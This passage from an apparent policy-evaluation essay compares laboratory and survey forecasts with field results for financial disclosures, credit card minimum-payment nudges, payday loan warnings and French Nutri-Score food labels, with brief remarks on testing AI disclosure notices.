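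Two experiments suggested that where a company reports comprehensive income affects readers' judgments, though it should make no difference to someone who reads everything. In *Comprehensive Income Reporting and Analysts' Valuation Judgments*, Hirst and Hopkins (1998) asked professional analysts to value a company that had boosted its net income by choosing when to sell investments that had risen in value. The analysts valued the company lower for this when comprehensive income appeared in a performance statement, which made the practice easy to see. In *Effects of Comprehensive-Income Characteristics on Nonprofessional Investors' Judgments*, Maines and McDaniel (2000) used business students as stand-ins for amateur investors. The students took in the information wherever it appeared, but volatile gains affected their opinion of the company only when the figures were in a performance statement.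 On the outcome ladder, the location changed the students' beliefs but not what they noticed or understood.

If that carried over to the market, investors should have given these gains more weight at companies that used the performance statement. *An Evaluation of SFAS No. 130 Comprehensive Income Disclosures* (Chambers, Linsmeier and colleagues, 2007) found that share prices reflected the gains after the rule took effect, but that investors appeared to pay more attention to them in the statement of changes in equity. Most companies reported the gains there, so investors had presumably learned to look for them in that statement.

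Companies chose for themselves where to report comprehensive income, so this evidence does not cleanly refute the experiments. Bamber and colleagues (2010), in *Comprehensive Income: Who's Afraid of Performance Reporting?*, found that chief executives whose pay depended more on the share price were less likely to use the performance statement. Apparently they too believed that readers would react to a prominent figure. Companies that reported volatile gains less prominently therefore differed from those that did not, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in pricing came from where the numbers appeared. In 2011 the FASB abolished the option of using the equity statement, a change in the direction the experiments supported.

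### One reader and a market price

An experiment on investors measures what individuals think after reading a document the researcher gave them. A share price depends on everyone who trades, and those with the most money and the best information influence it most, so the two measurements can differ widely even when both are correct.

A simple model shows by how much. Treat the price as an average of what investors think the company is worth, weighted by how much money each has ready to trade. Let w be the combined weight of the investors who respond to the new paragraph, and j the change in what they think the company is worth. The price then moves by

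w × j.

Suppose amateur investors have 5% of the weight in setting the share price, and the paragraph makes them value the company 4% lower. The price falls by 0.2%, which is roughly the smallest effect that Lennox and colleagues could reliably detect. If amateurs have 2% of the weight, the price falls by 0.08%, and their study would probably not detect it. The actual fall might be smaller still, because professionals who already knew about the risk would buy the slightly underpriced shares.

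The British finding that investors already knew about the risks cannot explain the result of Christensen, Glover and Wolfe's experiment, because their footnote group had the same information and still reacted less. The amateurs in the experiment responded to the fact that the information came from the auditor. There were probably too few amateurs in the market, with too little money, for their response to show in the price.

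One piece of field evidence fits this account. Minutti-Meza describes a study by Porumb and colleagues, which found that British companies got somewhat easier loan terms after the new audit reports arrived, and that companies with fewer reported risks did better. A bank deciding on a loan is closer to a participant in an experiment than a stock market is, because its staff read one company's file and reach their own decision, which no better-informed trader can quickly correct.

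The experiments were misleading if the rule was meant to put new information into share prices. If it was meant to help ordinary investors understand a company, share prices are a poor test of the rule. But the benefit to those investors is smaller than it looks, because buying at a price that already reflects the risk gives them some protection even if they read nothing.

People who meet a chatbot or a deepfake have no such protection, because no market averages their beliefs and a well-informed viewer of a fake video does not make it less convincing to the next viewer. That part of the accounting gap therefore shouldn't carry over to AI notices, though the effect of prior knowledge should, as the British chatbot experiment suggests.

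### Mechanism, direction and size

Accounting experimenters answer critics who cite the market evidence by arguing that experiments test the reasoning behind a proposed standard, a defense Kachelmeier and King (2002) made in *Using Laboratory Experiments to Evaluate Accounting Policy Issues*. On this view, a laboratory need not resemble a stock exchange. If a regulator claims that a disclosure will make investors more cautious, an experiment can test whether it has an effect, and in which direction, when everything else is held constant. The experiment is not meant to predict how much the share price would move.

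The FASB set up the Financial Accounting Standards Research Initiative, led by Robert Bloomfield, an experimental accounting researcher at Cornell University. The initiative was meant partly to run laboratory studies on proposals while the board was still drafting them. Such tests did not become a required step in writing a standard.

The defence works well for some of the evidence. Fuller showed why executives would disclose more, and companies did rewrite their footnotes. The comprehensive income experiments showed that readers give a number more weight when it is easy to find, though professional investors eventually overcame this habit.

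The juror experiments are a less reliable guide to direction, because the direction of the effect changed with the details of the case. A regulator could have picked an experiment to support either side. The PCAOB also needed to know the size of the effects, because it had to decide whether the benefits justified the costs, and it could not put a figure on either. A real benefit can be too small to detect in four years of share prices. Consumer credit regulators have better evidence on size, because researchers have tested disclosures on cardholders' real accounts.

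Experiments that find no effect may be more useful to a regulator. British auditors must also publish their materiality threshold, the size above which they consider an error important. An auditor who sets it at 4% of profit has to check more than one who sets it at 10%. Investors had told regulators they wanted the figure. Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of audit materiality disclosures on investors’ decision making*, gave 246 professional investors in Britain and the United States a short file on one company, with or without the threshold. Including it did not change their investment decisions, though they were slightly more inclined to invest when the threshold was 10%, which meant a less thorough audit. In follow-up experiments with 91 British professionals, fewer than one in ten answered questions about the threshold in line with auditing theory.

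Gutierrez and colleagues had also found that the threshold did not affect market reactions, though another study, by Amiram and colleagues, linked it to how investors priced earnings. The experiment came after the British rule, so it was not a forecast. But it could have been run in 2012 for a small fraction of what the rule cost, and the regulator would have learned that most of the intended readers did not understand the threshold. Professionals who misread it in a short file with no distractions are unlikely to understand it better in a 200-page annual report.

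## Did experiments predict the effects of consumer credit disclosures?

Every credit card bill has a minimum payment, the least a customer can pay without being charged a late fee. In Britain it is typically 1% of the balance plus interest and fees, or £5 if that is more. *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers to Pay Down Credit Card Debt* (Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, 2023) calculates that someone who owes £1,000 at 18.9% interest and pays only the minimum needs about 18 and a half years to clear the debt. Paying a fixed £25 a month, roughly the first minimum payment, clears it in five years and saves more than £750. Yet about a quarter of British card payments are at or near the minimum.

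A 2009 US law requires card statements to show the cost of paying only the minimum, but this has had little effect on debt. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tested a similar notice with a graph on the statements of nearly 30,000 customers. Members of a focus group had called the figures "shocking", but the notice had no effect on repayments, according to *Helping credit card users repay their debt* (Adams, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2018), the regulator's summary of its research.

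The FCA also considered the opposite approach, removing a number. The experiments behind that idea are among the best tests of whether a survey can predict what people do with their own money, because researchers later tried the same change on real accounts.

### What people said they would pay

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their judgments towards a number they have just seen, even when it is irrelevant. In *The Cost of Anchoring on Credit Card Minimum Payments*, Stewart (2009) suspected that minimum payments had this effect on how much people repay. He showed 413 people a mock bill for £435.76 and asked how much they would repay, given what they could afford. Some bills listed a minimum payment of £5.42 and others listed none. About 55% of each group said they would pay in full. The rest said they would pay an average of £99 if their bill listed the minimum and £175 if it did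 not.

Other researchers replicated the result several times. In a study for the FCA, *Increasing credit card payments using choice architecture* (2018), Adams, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues gave 699 people a larger mock bill, for £977.17. Leaving the minimum payment off the bill raised the average payment from £447 to £535.

The FCA's second experiment was much closer to real life. It surveyed British cardholders, who gave 7,938 responses on a copy of their lender's own payment screen. For a random group, the screen neither mentioned the minimum payment nor offered it as an option. These people said they would pay about 12 percentage points more of the balance, or £120 more on a £1,000 bill. The effect was largest, at 17 points, among people who already had an automatic payment set up for the minimum, and they seemed to be the customers a new rule would help most.

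The researchers also linked participants' answers to their card records. People who said they would pay in full, or only the minimum, tended to do so in real life, and those in financial difficulty were less likely to say they would pay more than the minimum. Adams and colleagues wrote that this gave them "even greater confidence" that hypothetical choices would carry over to real ones.

Guttman-Kenney and colleagues could not check whether customers would make larger payments, because no British lender ran the trial they wanted. They took the lenders' reluctance as a sign that the lenders also expected larger payments, which would have reduced their interest income.

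### A field trial of automatic payments

Two lenders did agree to test a related change. When British customers open a credit card account, they can set up a direct debit, an automatic monthly payment from their bank account, for the full balance, a fixed amount or the minimum. The researchers removed the minimum option for a random half of new customers. Those customers could still telephone and ask for it, so the change was a nudge, which alters how choices appear but leaves them all available.

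The main lender's trial covered 40,708 cards opened between February and May 2017. By the second statement, 36.9% of the control group had a direct debit for the minimum, compared with 9.6% of the treatment group. The second lender saw similarly large effects in the first week and withdrew because it was worried about them.

The next table shows the main lender's results after seven statements, with rows ordered roughly from the choice on the screen to the debt the FCA wanted to reduce.

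| Outcome | Control group | Effect of hiding the minimum (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct debit for the minimum | 35.5% | −21.7 |
| Direct debit for a fixed amount | 29.6% | +16.7 |
| Fixed direct debit that exceeds the minimum | 25.2% | +8.6 |
| Any direct debit | 78.1% | −4.4 |
| Paid exactly the minimum that month | 30.1% | −7.1 |
| Missed that month's payment | 3.7% | +0.4 |
| Debt left after paying, as a share of the balance | 69.4% | −0.5 (not clear of chance) |

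The nudge changed the choice it targeted, but customers' debt stayed about the same, both on the card in the trial and on their other cards.

Guttman-Kenney and colleagues traced this partly to customers choosing low fixed payments, often round numbers such as £50 or £100. As customers ran up debt on their new cards, the minimum payment rose above some of these amounts, and the lender then collected the minimum instead. Among nudged customers with a fixed direct debit, 78% had one above the minimum at the second statement, but only 66% at the seventh.

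Some customers who did not find the minimum payment on the menu set up no direct debit at all. They then had to remember to pay each month, and a few forgot.

The last offset came from customers who did have a direct debit. Many of these customers also make occasional large payments by hand, which made up 45% of what they paid in the control group. Over seven statements, nudged customers with a direct debit paid about £62 more automatically and about £57 less by hand. This comparison is less reliable than the rest because the nudge affected who had a direct debit.

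If the researchers had measured only enrolment, they would have expected debt to fall by about 4.5%, but the trial's debt data make a fall of more than about 1.7% unlikely. They calculated the 4.5% by taking the average debt of control customers with each type of direct debit, and of those with none, and weighting these averages by the treatment group's mix of choices. Control customers with fixed payments owed less than those who paid the minimum, so the shift towards fixed payments lowered the predicted average. This calculation assumes that customers whom the screen steers into a fixed payment will behave like those who chose it unprompted, who probably have more spare cash or are keener to clear their debt.

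The second lender seems to have made the same inference when it withdrew, treating its early enrolment figures as a forecast of the final result, even though it knew its customers well and had a financial stake in the answer.

The researchers' best explanation is that customers had little money to spare. They could see daily bank balances for 3,753 customers. On a typical day, about 10% of these customers had a zero or negative balance, but about half had done so at least once in the previous 90 days. Someone who runs out of money before payday has good reason to keep the automatic payment low.

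### Hiding the minimum from people with real bills

The direct debit trial did not test the original idea. It changed a decision that customers make once, when they open the card, while the survey was about the payment they make by hand each month. Anchoring might still have affected those monthly payments.

In *Targeting Higher Credit Card Payments*, Guttman-Kenney (2025) ran an experiment with an American lender that takes payments through an app. From March 2025, the app showed 6,714 customers one of three payment screens at random. The control screen let customers pay the full balance, half the statement balance, the minimum, or any amount they typed in. One treatment screen left out the minimum, and the other left out both the minimum and the half-balance option.

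Neither treatment raised payments. Over six statements, customers in the control group paid about 35% of their balance on average. The estimated effect was −0.7 percentage points for the screen without the minimum and +0.3 points for the screen without either option. The 95% ranges exclude a rise of more than about 2 points, whereas the British survey had found a rise of 12.4 points.

In records of what customers tapped, about 34% of the control group's first choices were below the minimum, counting people who chose nothing. This rose to 53% without the minimum on the screen, and to 64% without either option. The app then told these customers that their payment was too low and what the minimum was, and they commonly changed their answer to that amount or slightly more. Fewer customers paid exactly the minimum, but some just rounded it up to the next dollar.

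On this evidence, people treat the minimum payment as a target, which they try to reach to avoid a late fee. Hiding a target mostly makes people look for it, whereas hiding an anchor that pulled payments down should raise them. If anything, the minimum was raising payments, since so many customers had first tried to pay less than that.

The result may not apply to other customers, because those in the experiment had low credit scores and an average credit limit of only about $290. Only 4% had kept at least $1,001 in their accounts throughout the 90 days before the experiment. For that group, the screen without either option raised payments by an estimated 5.9 points, but the range of about −3 to +15 is too wide to show whether hiding the minimum works on people with cash to spare.

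But such people are scarce elsewhere too. Guttman-Kenney reports that only 11% of customers in the British bank data had kept at least £1,001 over a similar period. Even if all of them had paid 12.4 points more and everyone else's payments had stayed the same, the average would have risen by about 1.4 points. The British survey had also found smaller effects among people who reported high financial distress, an early sign that the average effect depended on who had money.

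By then the FCA had announced plans to consult on a rule requiring lenders to hide the minimum. It paused the plan, partly because of the pandemic and partly to wait for evidence on its other credit card rules. Without that delay, Britain might have adopted the rule based largely on evidence from hypothetical payments.

### Accurate answers and a wrong forecast

The FCA's researchers tested their survey against real behaviour and it passed, but they could test only half of what they needed to know.

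Let S₀ be the average payment people report in the survey when the screen shows the minimum, and S₁ the average when it does not. Let R₀ and R₁ be the real payments in the same two situations. The records showed that answers under the ordinary screen resembled real payments, so S₀ was close to R₀. A forecast of the rule's effect needs something else:

S₁ − S₀ = R₁ − R₀.

If payments in the experiment matched real payments when the minimum was shown, the experiment predicted the effect of hiding the minimum correctly only if the two also matched when it was hidden. Nobody had observed real payments with the minimum hidden, because no lender had ever hidden it. The comparison with card records therefore provided no evidence about the part of the forecast that turned out to be wrong.

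A survey can accurately capture how people respond to a familiar screen but mispredict how they will respond to a new one, because they can report their habits but have to imagine how they would react to a change. The partial payments Stewart's participants chose also matched the pattern of real ones as long as the bill showed a minimum. But an imaginary payment does not leave anyone short of money before payday. In the British survey, people who entered less than the minimum got a warning similar to the one in the American app, but hiding the minimum did not make participants more likely to end up below it. Instead, they said they would pay more.

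Researchers could make the same mistake when testing AI notices. Suppose a survey tests a notice for a chatbot that answers customers' questions about refunds. Among participants who see no notice, 10% say they would check the chatbot's answer against the shop's policy, which matches the shop's own records. Among those who see the notice, 12% say they would. The match at 10% shows that people can describe their habits, but it is no evidence that the notice would cause the same rise in the shop. To test that, researchers would need to run the survey with a notice whose real effect they already knew and see whether the survey reproduced it.

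Hypothetical experiments can still be useful despite results like these. Gandhi and colleagues (2025), whom Guttman-Kenney cites, compared hypothetical versions of five nudges with field experiments and found that the two generally agreed on the direction of the effect but often differed widely on its size. For the minimum payment, the survey correctly predicted that fewer people would pay exactly the minimum, but it was wrong about the amount of money, which was the reason for the proposed rule.

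### A payday loan warning that worked about as predicted

The record is better for payday loans, which are typically for a few hundred dollars and fall due on the borrower's next payday. The usual fee is about $15 per $100 borrowed, which works out to around 400% a year, and many borrowers renew the loan repeatedly.

Bertrand and Morse (2010), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tested warnings at 77 shops of a large American lender in 11 states. In 2008, the shops gave borrowers their cash in envelopes that carried one of three messages or, for the control group, the usual design. The researchers randomized the envelopes by day at each shop, because busy staff could not have kept track of a different version for each customer. They then followed 1,441 borrowers in the lender's records for up to four months.

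The most effective envelope added up the fees in dollars, showing that borrowing $300 for three months would cost $270 from a payday lender and $15 on a credit card. People in the control group borrowed in 54.2% of the pay periods that followed. Among people who received this envelope, the share was 5.9 percentage points lower, a fall of 11%. The other messages, which compared annual interest rates or showed how often people renew their loans, had less consistent effects on whether people borrowed.

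A law might not have the same effect. Only about a fifth of the borrowers whom staff approached agreed to take part. One chain had cooperated for two weeks, but a law would also bind lenders that would rather customers ignored the message. *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a post on the bankruptcy and credit blog Credit Slips, made this objection, noting that the trial had held lenders' behaviour constant. Lenders who lost customers might raise their fees or find ways to play down the warning.

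From January 2012, Texas required lenders to give borrowers a sheet combining all three messages before every loan. *The Effects of Disclosure and Enforcement on Payday Lending in Texas* (Wang and Burke, 2021) compares lending in Texas with lending in states whose rules had not changed, over the six months before and the six months after the rule took effect. It uses loan records that the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had collected from several lenders. Lending in Texas followed the same trend as in the other states until the rule took effect, then fell by 13% relative to them.

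Wang and Burke found little sign that lenders had offset the rule. Texas does not cap payday loan fees, so lenders could have raised them, but prices barely moved. Shops did not close either. Austin and Dallas had passed stricter local limits that took effect on the same day, so Wang and Burke also ran the analysis without those cities and got a similar result.

The forecast of an 11% fall in how often people borrowed was close to the outcome in Texas, where the total value of loans fell by 13% and the number of loans, which is the fairer comparison, fell by about as much. Bertrand and Morse also estimated that the best envelope reduced the amount people borrowed by 23%, nearly twice the fall in Texas. That estimate depended on a statistical model for data with many zeros, and they noted that a simpler model gave smaller figures.

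The trial and the Texas rule also reduced borrowing in somewhat different ways. The trial followed people who had just taken out a loan and measured whether they borrowed again. In Texas, people who took out a loan were no less likely to renew it, and the fall seems to have come from people who never started borrowing. Some of the close match between the figures may therefore be luck. The rule also gave borrowers the warning every time, while the trial gave it only once, which should have made the rule's effect stronger.

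Still, the payday trial had two advantages over the credit card survey. Its participants were real borrowers deciding about real loans, and the researchers measured borrowing itself, which the Texas rule was meant to reduce. The direct debit trial had these advantages too. Its debt figures were a sound guide for the FCA, but its enrolment figures would have been misleading.

The payday warning may also have been easier to act on, because a borrower could respond by not taking out a loan, while a cardholder had to find more money. This is a guess based on two products that differ in many other ways, but it would explain why cost information reduced payday borrowing and did so little on credit card statements. Economists generally expect disclosures to have small effects on prices and quantities, and Wang and Burke's references for this view include work on credit cards and mortgages, such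 as Lacko and Pappalardo (2010).

Even an accurate forecast can leave out what a legislator needs to choose between policies. The local limits in Austin and Dallas capped the size of a loan relative to income and required borrowers to repay at least a quarter of it with each renewal. After the cities began enforcing them in May and June 2012, lending fell by 61% in Austin and 44% in Dallas. The warning reduced lending much less, but it left borrowers free to take the loan.

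The trial and the Texas study also covered only short periods. Texas Appleseed's *Payday and Auto Title Lending in Texas* (2023), an advocacy group's analysis of the state regulator's data, found that the value of new payday and car title loans fell by 9% between 2012 and 2015, while the fees that borrowers paid rose by 34%. Loans repaid in instalments, which the group calls a key driver of the higher fees, more than doubled. The warning was already compulsory throughout those years, and the figures have no comparison group, so they do not show that the warning failed or caused the shift. But they do show that borrowing can fall while fees rise, and the 2008 trial had forecast only the fall in borrowing.

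## Did experiments predict the effects of food labels?

In January 2016, a French health law recommended a common, voluntary nutrition label for the front of food packages. The government still had to choose the design. According to the official evaluation by DGS (the health ministry's public health directorate) and FFAS (a fund co-founded by the food industry), the minister asked them to test the candidate designs on real shoppers first.

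A separate team tested the same four labels in a laboratory that autumn. Because the two experiments took place in the same country at the same time, they are an unusually good test of how well one experiment predicts another. For credit cards, researchers had to compare a British survey with a trial on an American app years later.

### Four labels in sixty supermarkets

Two of the labels sum up a product in a single mark. Nutri-Score, which nutrition researchers developed, grades it from A (green) to E (dark orange). SENS, which retailers backed, shows a coloured triangle with advice on how often to eat the product. The other two give separate figures for calories, fat, sugars and salt. Nutri-Repère, which the food industry association chose, adds blue bars, and Nutri-Couleurs marks the nutrients green, amber or red, like the British traffic light label.

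*Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial. The researchers drew 60 supermarkets at random from 174 in three large chains. Ten received each label and 20 served as controls. From late September to early December 2016, research assistants put 1.9 million stickers on 1,266 products in four categories: fresh prepared foods such as pizza and quiche, pastries, bread, and canned meals. Leaflets and signs explained the label. Loyalty cards recorded 1,668,301 purchases during the last six weeks of the trial and the same weeks of 2015, so the researchers could compare how each shopper's purchases changed in stores with and without labels.

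The fund that managed the trial had ties to the association behind Nutri-Repère, but that label had the smallest effect on shopping baskets, so there is little sign that these ties biased the result.

Nutri-Score did best, raising purchases of the healthiest third of products in each category by 14%. In an average category, that was an increase from about 142 to about 163 purchases per 1,000 shoppers over six weeks. Purchases of the middle third, the least healthy third and products without a label did not clearly change.

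The researchers scored the whole basket with the British Food Standards Agency's nutrient score, which runs from −15 for the healthiest foods to +40 for the least healthy. Nutri-Score improved the average basket of labelled products by 0.142 points. The standard deviation across products was 7.31 points, so Cohen's d was about 0.02, a tenth of what Cohen called a small effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of 0.31 points to a worsening of 0.03, so the result was not significant at the 5% level.

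Even 1.7 million purchases leave this in doubt because the researchers randomised stores, not shoppers, and only ten stores had Nutri-Score. A broken freezer or a local promotion in one of them would affect thousands of purchases.

### The same labels in a laboratory

Crosetto, Lacroix and colleagues (2019), in *Nutritional and economic impact of five alternative front-of-pack nutritional labels*, gave 691 people in Grenoble a paper catalogue of 290 foods and asked them to shop for two days' meals for their household. Participants then learned that they would shop again. This time, five groups received a catalogue with a nutrition label on almost every product, and a sixth group the original catalogue. The five labels were the four from the supermarkets and a French version of Australia's Health Star Rating. Participants knew they would actually have to buy some of the items from one of their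 two baskets.

This experiment was much more careful than a survey about an imaginary bill, but it still greatly overstated the effect. The table shows how much each label improved the nutrient score of the average basket, in points.

| Label | Laboratory | Supermarkets | Laboratory effect divided by supermarket effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | 2.65 | 0.142 | 19 |
| Nutri-Couleurs | 1.40 | 0.115 | 12 |
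| Nutri-Repère | 1.02 | 0.024 | 43 |
| SENS | 0.81 | 0.062 | 13 |
| Average effect | 1.47 | 0.086 | 17 |

Dubois and colleagues report that effects were 17 times smaller in the supermarkets than in the laboratory. They divided the average laboratory effect by the average supermarket effect, as in the last row. Averaging the four ratios instead gives 22, because Nutri-Repère's supermarket effect was so close to zero that its ratio is huge. None of the four supermarket effects was statistically distinguishable from zero, so the factor of 17 is very uncertain. But chance cannot explain the whole gap. Even if Nutri-Score's real effect was at the top of its range, 0.31 points, the laboratory figure was more than eight times too high.

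The two studies also measured slightly different things, which explains some of the gap. The laboratory score covered the whole basket, so it improved when someone swapped a pastry for an apple, whereas the supermarket score covered labelled products within one category at a time and did not capture that swap. Much of the rest probably arose because people looked more closely at the labels in the laboratory, where they were explained, printed prominently and put on nearly everything.

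The laboratory results also suggested that people would buy more of the best-rated foods and fewer of the worst. In the supermarkets, only the increase in best-rated foods was clear. For the least healthy third, the estimate was 7 fewer purchases per 1,000 shoppers in an average category, with a range from 32 fewer to 18 more. The trial did not find a useful fall, but it could not rule one out.

### Did the laboratory pick the right label?

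The laboratory experiment was better at predicting which label would work best, which was what the minister mainly needed to know. Nutri-Score came first and Nutri-Couleurs second among the four labels in both studies. The laboratory and supermarket effects had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose exactly in line with each other.

With only four labels, that is weak evidence. If the two sets of results were unrelated, a correlation at least this high would occur about one time in eleven, and both studies would pick the same winner one time in four. The supermarket ranking is also uncertain. Nutri-Score clearly beat SENS and Nutri-Repère, but not Nutri-Couleurs, on purchases of the healthiest products. No label clearly beat any other on the nutritional quality of the whole basket.

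Both studies also measured success with the British score, which is the basis of Nutri-Score's grades. A shopper who followed Nutri-Score perfectly would improve on that measure almost by definition. SENS uses a different formula, so Nutri-Score may have had an advantage in both studies.

Still, France made Nutri-Score its official label in October 2017, partly because of the laboratory study. The trial in 60 supermarkets would have led to the same choice of label as the laboratory study, in which 691 people used a catalogue. Crosetto and colleagues had designed the laboratory study to compare labels. They wrote that magnifying people's awareness of the labels might make the absolute effects unrealistic but would allow a fair comparison between designs.

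Partial labelling may explain some of the difference between the laboratory and supermarket results. European rules did not allow France to force companies to take part, and more than a third of the purchases in the supermarket data were of products without a label. Dubois and colleagues describe an American study by Nikolova and Inman in which a retailer graded every food in eight categories on its shelf tags, in about 100 stores over six months. Shoppers switched to products with better scores. However, a trial that gave 1,357 shoppers nutrition labels through a smartphone app found no significant effect on their purchases over four weeks, so the evidence on this point is mixed.

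### Shoppers who could rank the food

The researchers also interviewed shoppers in 20 of the 60 supermarkets, before and during the trial. They asked whether people had seen a nutrition label on the packages, then showed them three products from the same category to rank from most to least healthy, using the label where there was one.

| Label | Shoppers who had noticed it | Change in share ranking correctly, compared with control stores (percentage points) | Extra purchases of the healthiest third, per 1,000 shoppers in an average category |
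|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | 48% | +36 | 21 |
| SENS | 46% | +18 | 6 |
| Nutri-Couleurs | 31% | −30 | 12 |
| Nutri-Repère | 37% | −37 | 9 |

Only Nutri-Score's figure in the last column is clear of chance at the 5% level.

With Nutri-Score, 89% of shoppers ranked the products correctly, up from 56% before the trial. Few labels of any kind improve understanding that much, yet the average basket barely changed. The interviewers had told people to look at the label, so they measured what shoppers can do once they pay attention. More than half of shoppers in these stores had not noticed the label. Shoppers may also choose a quiche even when they know a salad is healthier.

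Understanding was not much better at predicting which label would come second. Nutri-Couleurs seems to have confused people, since the share who ranked the products correctly fell from 61% to 28%, but it came second in purchases of healthy products. A regulator relying on the ranking test would have put SENS second. The purchase figures for these two labels are too close to show which was better, and they show no gap as large as the one in understanding.

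Other studies also found that people could understand a label better without choosing differently. *Consumers' food choices, understanding and perceptions*, a Belgian online experiment, found that Nutri-Score was again the best label for ranking foods, but people's food choices did not differ significantly between labels. Nutrition Insight's *Nutri-Score's colorful labeling draws attention but doesn't influence healthier choices, study finds* reports that in an eye-tracking study of 199 German shoppers, led by Clara Mehlhose at the University of Göttingen, coloured labels attracted more attention but did not lead to healthier choices.

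The Belgian result suggests that even a cheap online study can detect this gap between how people rank foods and which ones they choose, as long as it tests both. The European Commission's published account of its AI icon test covers noticeability and clarity, measures on which food labels also did well.

### A forecast of 7,680 deaths avoided

The size of the laboratory effect mattered when researchers used it to estimate how many lives a label would save. In 2019, Egnell, Crosetto and colleagues, in *Modelling the impact of different front-of-package nutrition labels on mortality*, did this in three steps:

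1. They calculated how much each label had changed the calories, fat, salt, fibre, fruit and vegetables in the laboratory baskets.
2. They applied the same percentage changes to the diets that 81,421 people had recorded for a large French health study. Nutri-Score had cut the calories in the baskets by about 9%, so they lowered the average daily intake from 1,976 to 1,798 kilocalories.
3. They put both diets into a model that uses published research on diet and disease to estimate deaths.

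The model estimated that Nutri-Score would prevent or delay 7,680 deaths, or 3.4% of all French deaths from diet-related chronic disease. The range, 6,636 to 8,732, reflects uncertainty about how diet affects disease, but not the risk that people would respond less in shops than in a laboratory. A separate pessimistic scenario, based on the quarter of participants whose baskets improved least or got worse, still gave an estimate of 1,808 deaths prevented or delayed.

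If deaths fell in proportion to the nutrient score, the effect measured in the supermarkets would prevent only about 400. This calculation is crude, because the trial covered four kinds of food and the relationship may not be proportional, but it suggests that the forecast was less precise than its range made it look. The health ministry had already published the results of the supermarket trial in 2017. Egnell and colleagues acknowledged that their effects were larger than those in other studies, and that their laboratory experiment, in which every product carried a label, may have overstated the effect of a voluntary label. Dubois and colleagues later suggested running the model again with their own smaller estimates.

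Small changes in diet can still matter when millions of people make them. Dubois and colleagues cite research in which men whose diets were one point worse on the same score had a 16% higher risk of obesity. But the people in that research chose their own diets, and people who eat better differ in other ways. The research also measured whole diets, whereas the 0.142 points apply only to labelled products in four categories.

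The ranking of the labels also changed when the outcome was deaths. The laboratory's nutrient score had put Nutri-Couleurs ahead of Nutri-Repère, but the mortality model put Nutri-Repère ahead, with 4,223 deaths avoided against 3,583. People who saw the traffic light colours of Nutri-Couleurs had cut back on fat but also bought less fruit, and fruit has a strong effect in the model. Nutri-Score ranked first, the Health Star Rating second and SENS last on both measures.

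### Labels on restaurant menus

Experiments on menus also overstated the effects of labels, but by less. Long and colleagues (2015) combined studies of calorie counts on menus. In laboratory and online studies, the counts cut the average meal by 18 kilocalories, about as much as a teaspoon of sugar. In restaurants, the cut was 8 kilocalories and not statistically significant, so the true effect there could have been zero.

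Newer reviews find small effects. Cadario and Chandon (2020) combined field experiments, mostly in restaurants, and found an effect of d = 0.10 for labels that only give figures and 0.17 for labels that also interpret them, for example with colours. Only the effect of the interpretive labels was statistically significant. *Beyond Nutrient Profiling*, a 2026 review, concludes that Nutri-Score can modestly improve purchases, though the improvement varies with the setting and the type of food.

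The health ministry also wanted to know whether Nutri-Score would work on menus. INSEAD Knowledge's *When Nutrition Labels Work*, a summary by the researchers' business school, describes three studies with the sandwich chain Pomme de Pain. In an online experiment, 812 people chose a meal from the chain's menu, and the meals were 10% healthier when the menu showed Nutri-Score. The researchers then recorded about 200,000 meals over 30 weeks in four restaurants, two in the Paris suburbs and two in lower-income towns in northern France. In each area, one restaurant showed the grades and the other did not. Meals became 2.3% healthier in the Paris suburbs and 1% less healthy in the north.

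| Label | Laboratory or online effect | Effect in shops or restaurants | How much larger the early estimate was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four labels on packages (average) | 1.47 points | 0.086 points | 17 times |
| Calories on menus | 18 kcal | 8 kcal | About twice |
| Nutri-Score on menus, Paris suburbs | 10% | 2.3% | About 4 times |
| Nutri-Score on menus, northern France | 10% | −1% | Opposite direction |

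These cases don't provide a standard number by which a regulator could divide laboratory results to correct for laboratory conditions. The field estimates are also uncertain. The Pomme de Pain study compared single restaurants, so a new manager or a rival opening across the street could have produced a difference of 1% or 2%.

The third study suggests that the difference between the two areas was real. It was another experiment on menu choices, with 929 people who were representative of France in income, occupation and location. Nutri-Score made the meals of middle-class and big-city participants 8% to 14% healthier but had no significant effect on the meals of the poorest participants or people in provincial towns. These last two groups cared less about nutrition when they chose a meal. An experiment away from the restaurants could therefore detect who would respond, once it included enough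 people from each group and reported their results separately. However, this experiment took place after the restaurant study, so it explained the result rather than predicting it.

Asking customers for their opinion would not have revealed the problem. In the restaurant study, 93% thought showing the grades was a good idea, and 85% said the grades helped them eat better.

*An Evaluation of the Nutri-Score System*, a 2022 review, describes a trial in a university cafeteria where Mora-Garcia and colleagues gave information about Nutri-Score to some of 484 customers, chosen at random. These customers were 10% more likely to buy a healthier item, but they did not buy fewer unhealthy ones, so they ended up with more calories and a larger bill. They had added healthy food without replacing anything, and roughly the same thing happened in the 60 supermarkets. A researcher who counted only healthy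 items would have recorded a success in both places.

### France after the label

French shoppers quickly got to know Nutri-Score once it was official. *Appropriation of the Front-of-Pack Nutrition Label Nutri-Score across the French Population* reports that 81.5% of people knew of it by May 2019, after a national campaign and a rise in the number of labelled products from under 800 to 5,700 in a year. A smaller but growing share said it had changed what they bought. *Nutri-Score and product prices* (2026), from the national public health agency Santé publique France, reports that 99% of people now know the label and 68% of those say they take it into account when buying food.

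These figures don't help much in checking the forecasts, because they describe what people know and what they say they do. The restaurant customers had shown that this can differ greatly from what people order. The government's review, *Évaluation à 3 ans du logo nutritionnel Nutri-Score* (2021), also used people's own reports to study purchases. Sales data would be better, but the national rollout had no control group, because every region got the label and companies chose when to join. The 2016 trial may therefore remain the best estimate of how French supermarket shoppers responded, although it covered the label's first weeks in four categories, before the national campaign and when most products in the store had no label.

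### What producers did

Neither French experiment could measure how companies would react, because both used products that already existed. The ten-week trial in ten shops gave manufacturers too little time to change their recipes and no reason to do so. INSEAD Knowledge's *What's Up Front?*, in which two of the trial's researchers summarise their results, suggests that the label's real impact may come from companies that change recipes to earn a better grade or advertise their healthier foods more. Many food executives worried that such labels would transform their industry.

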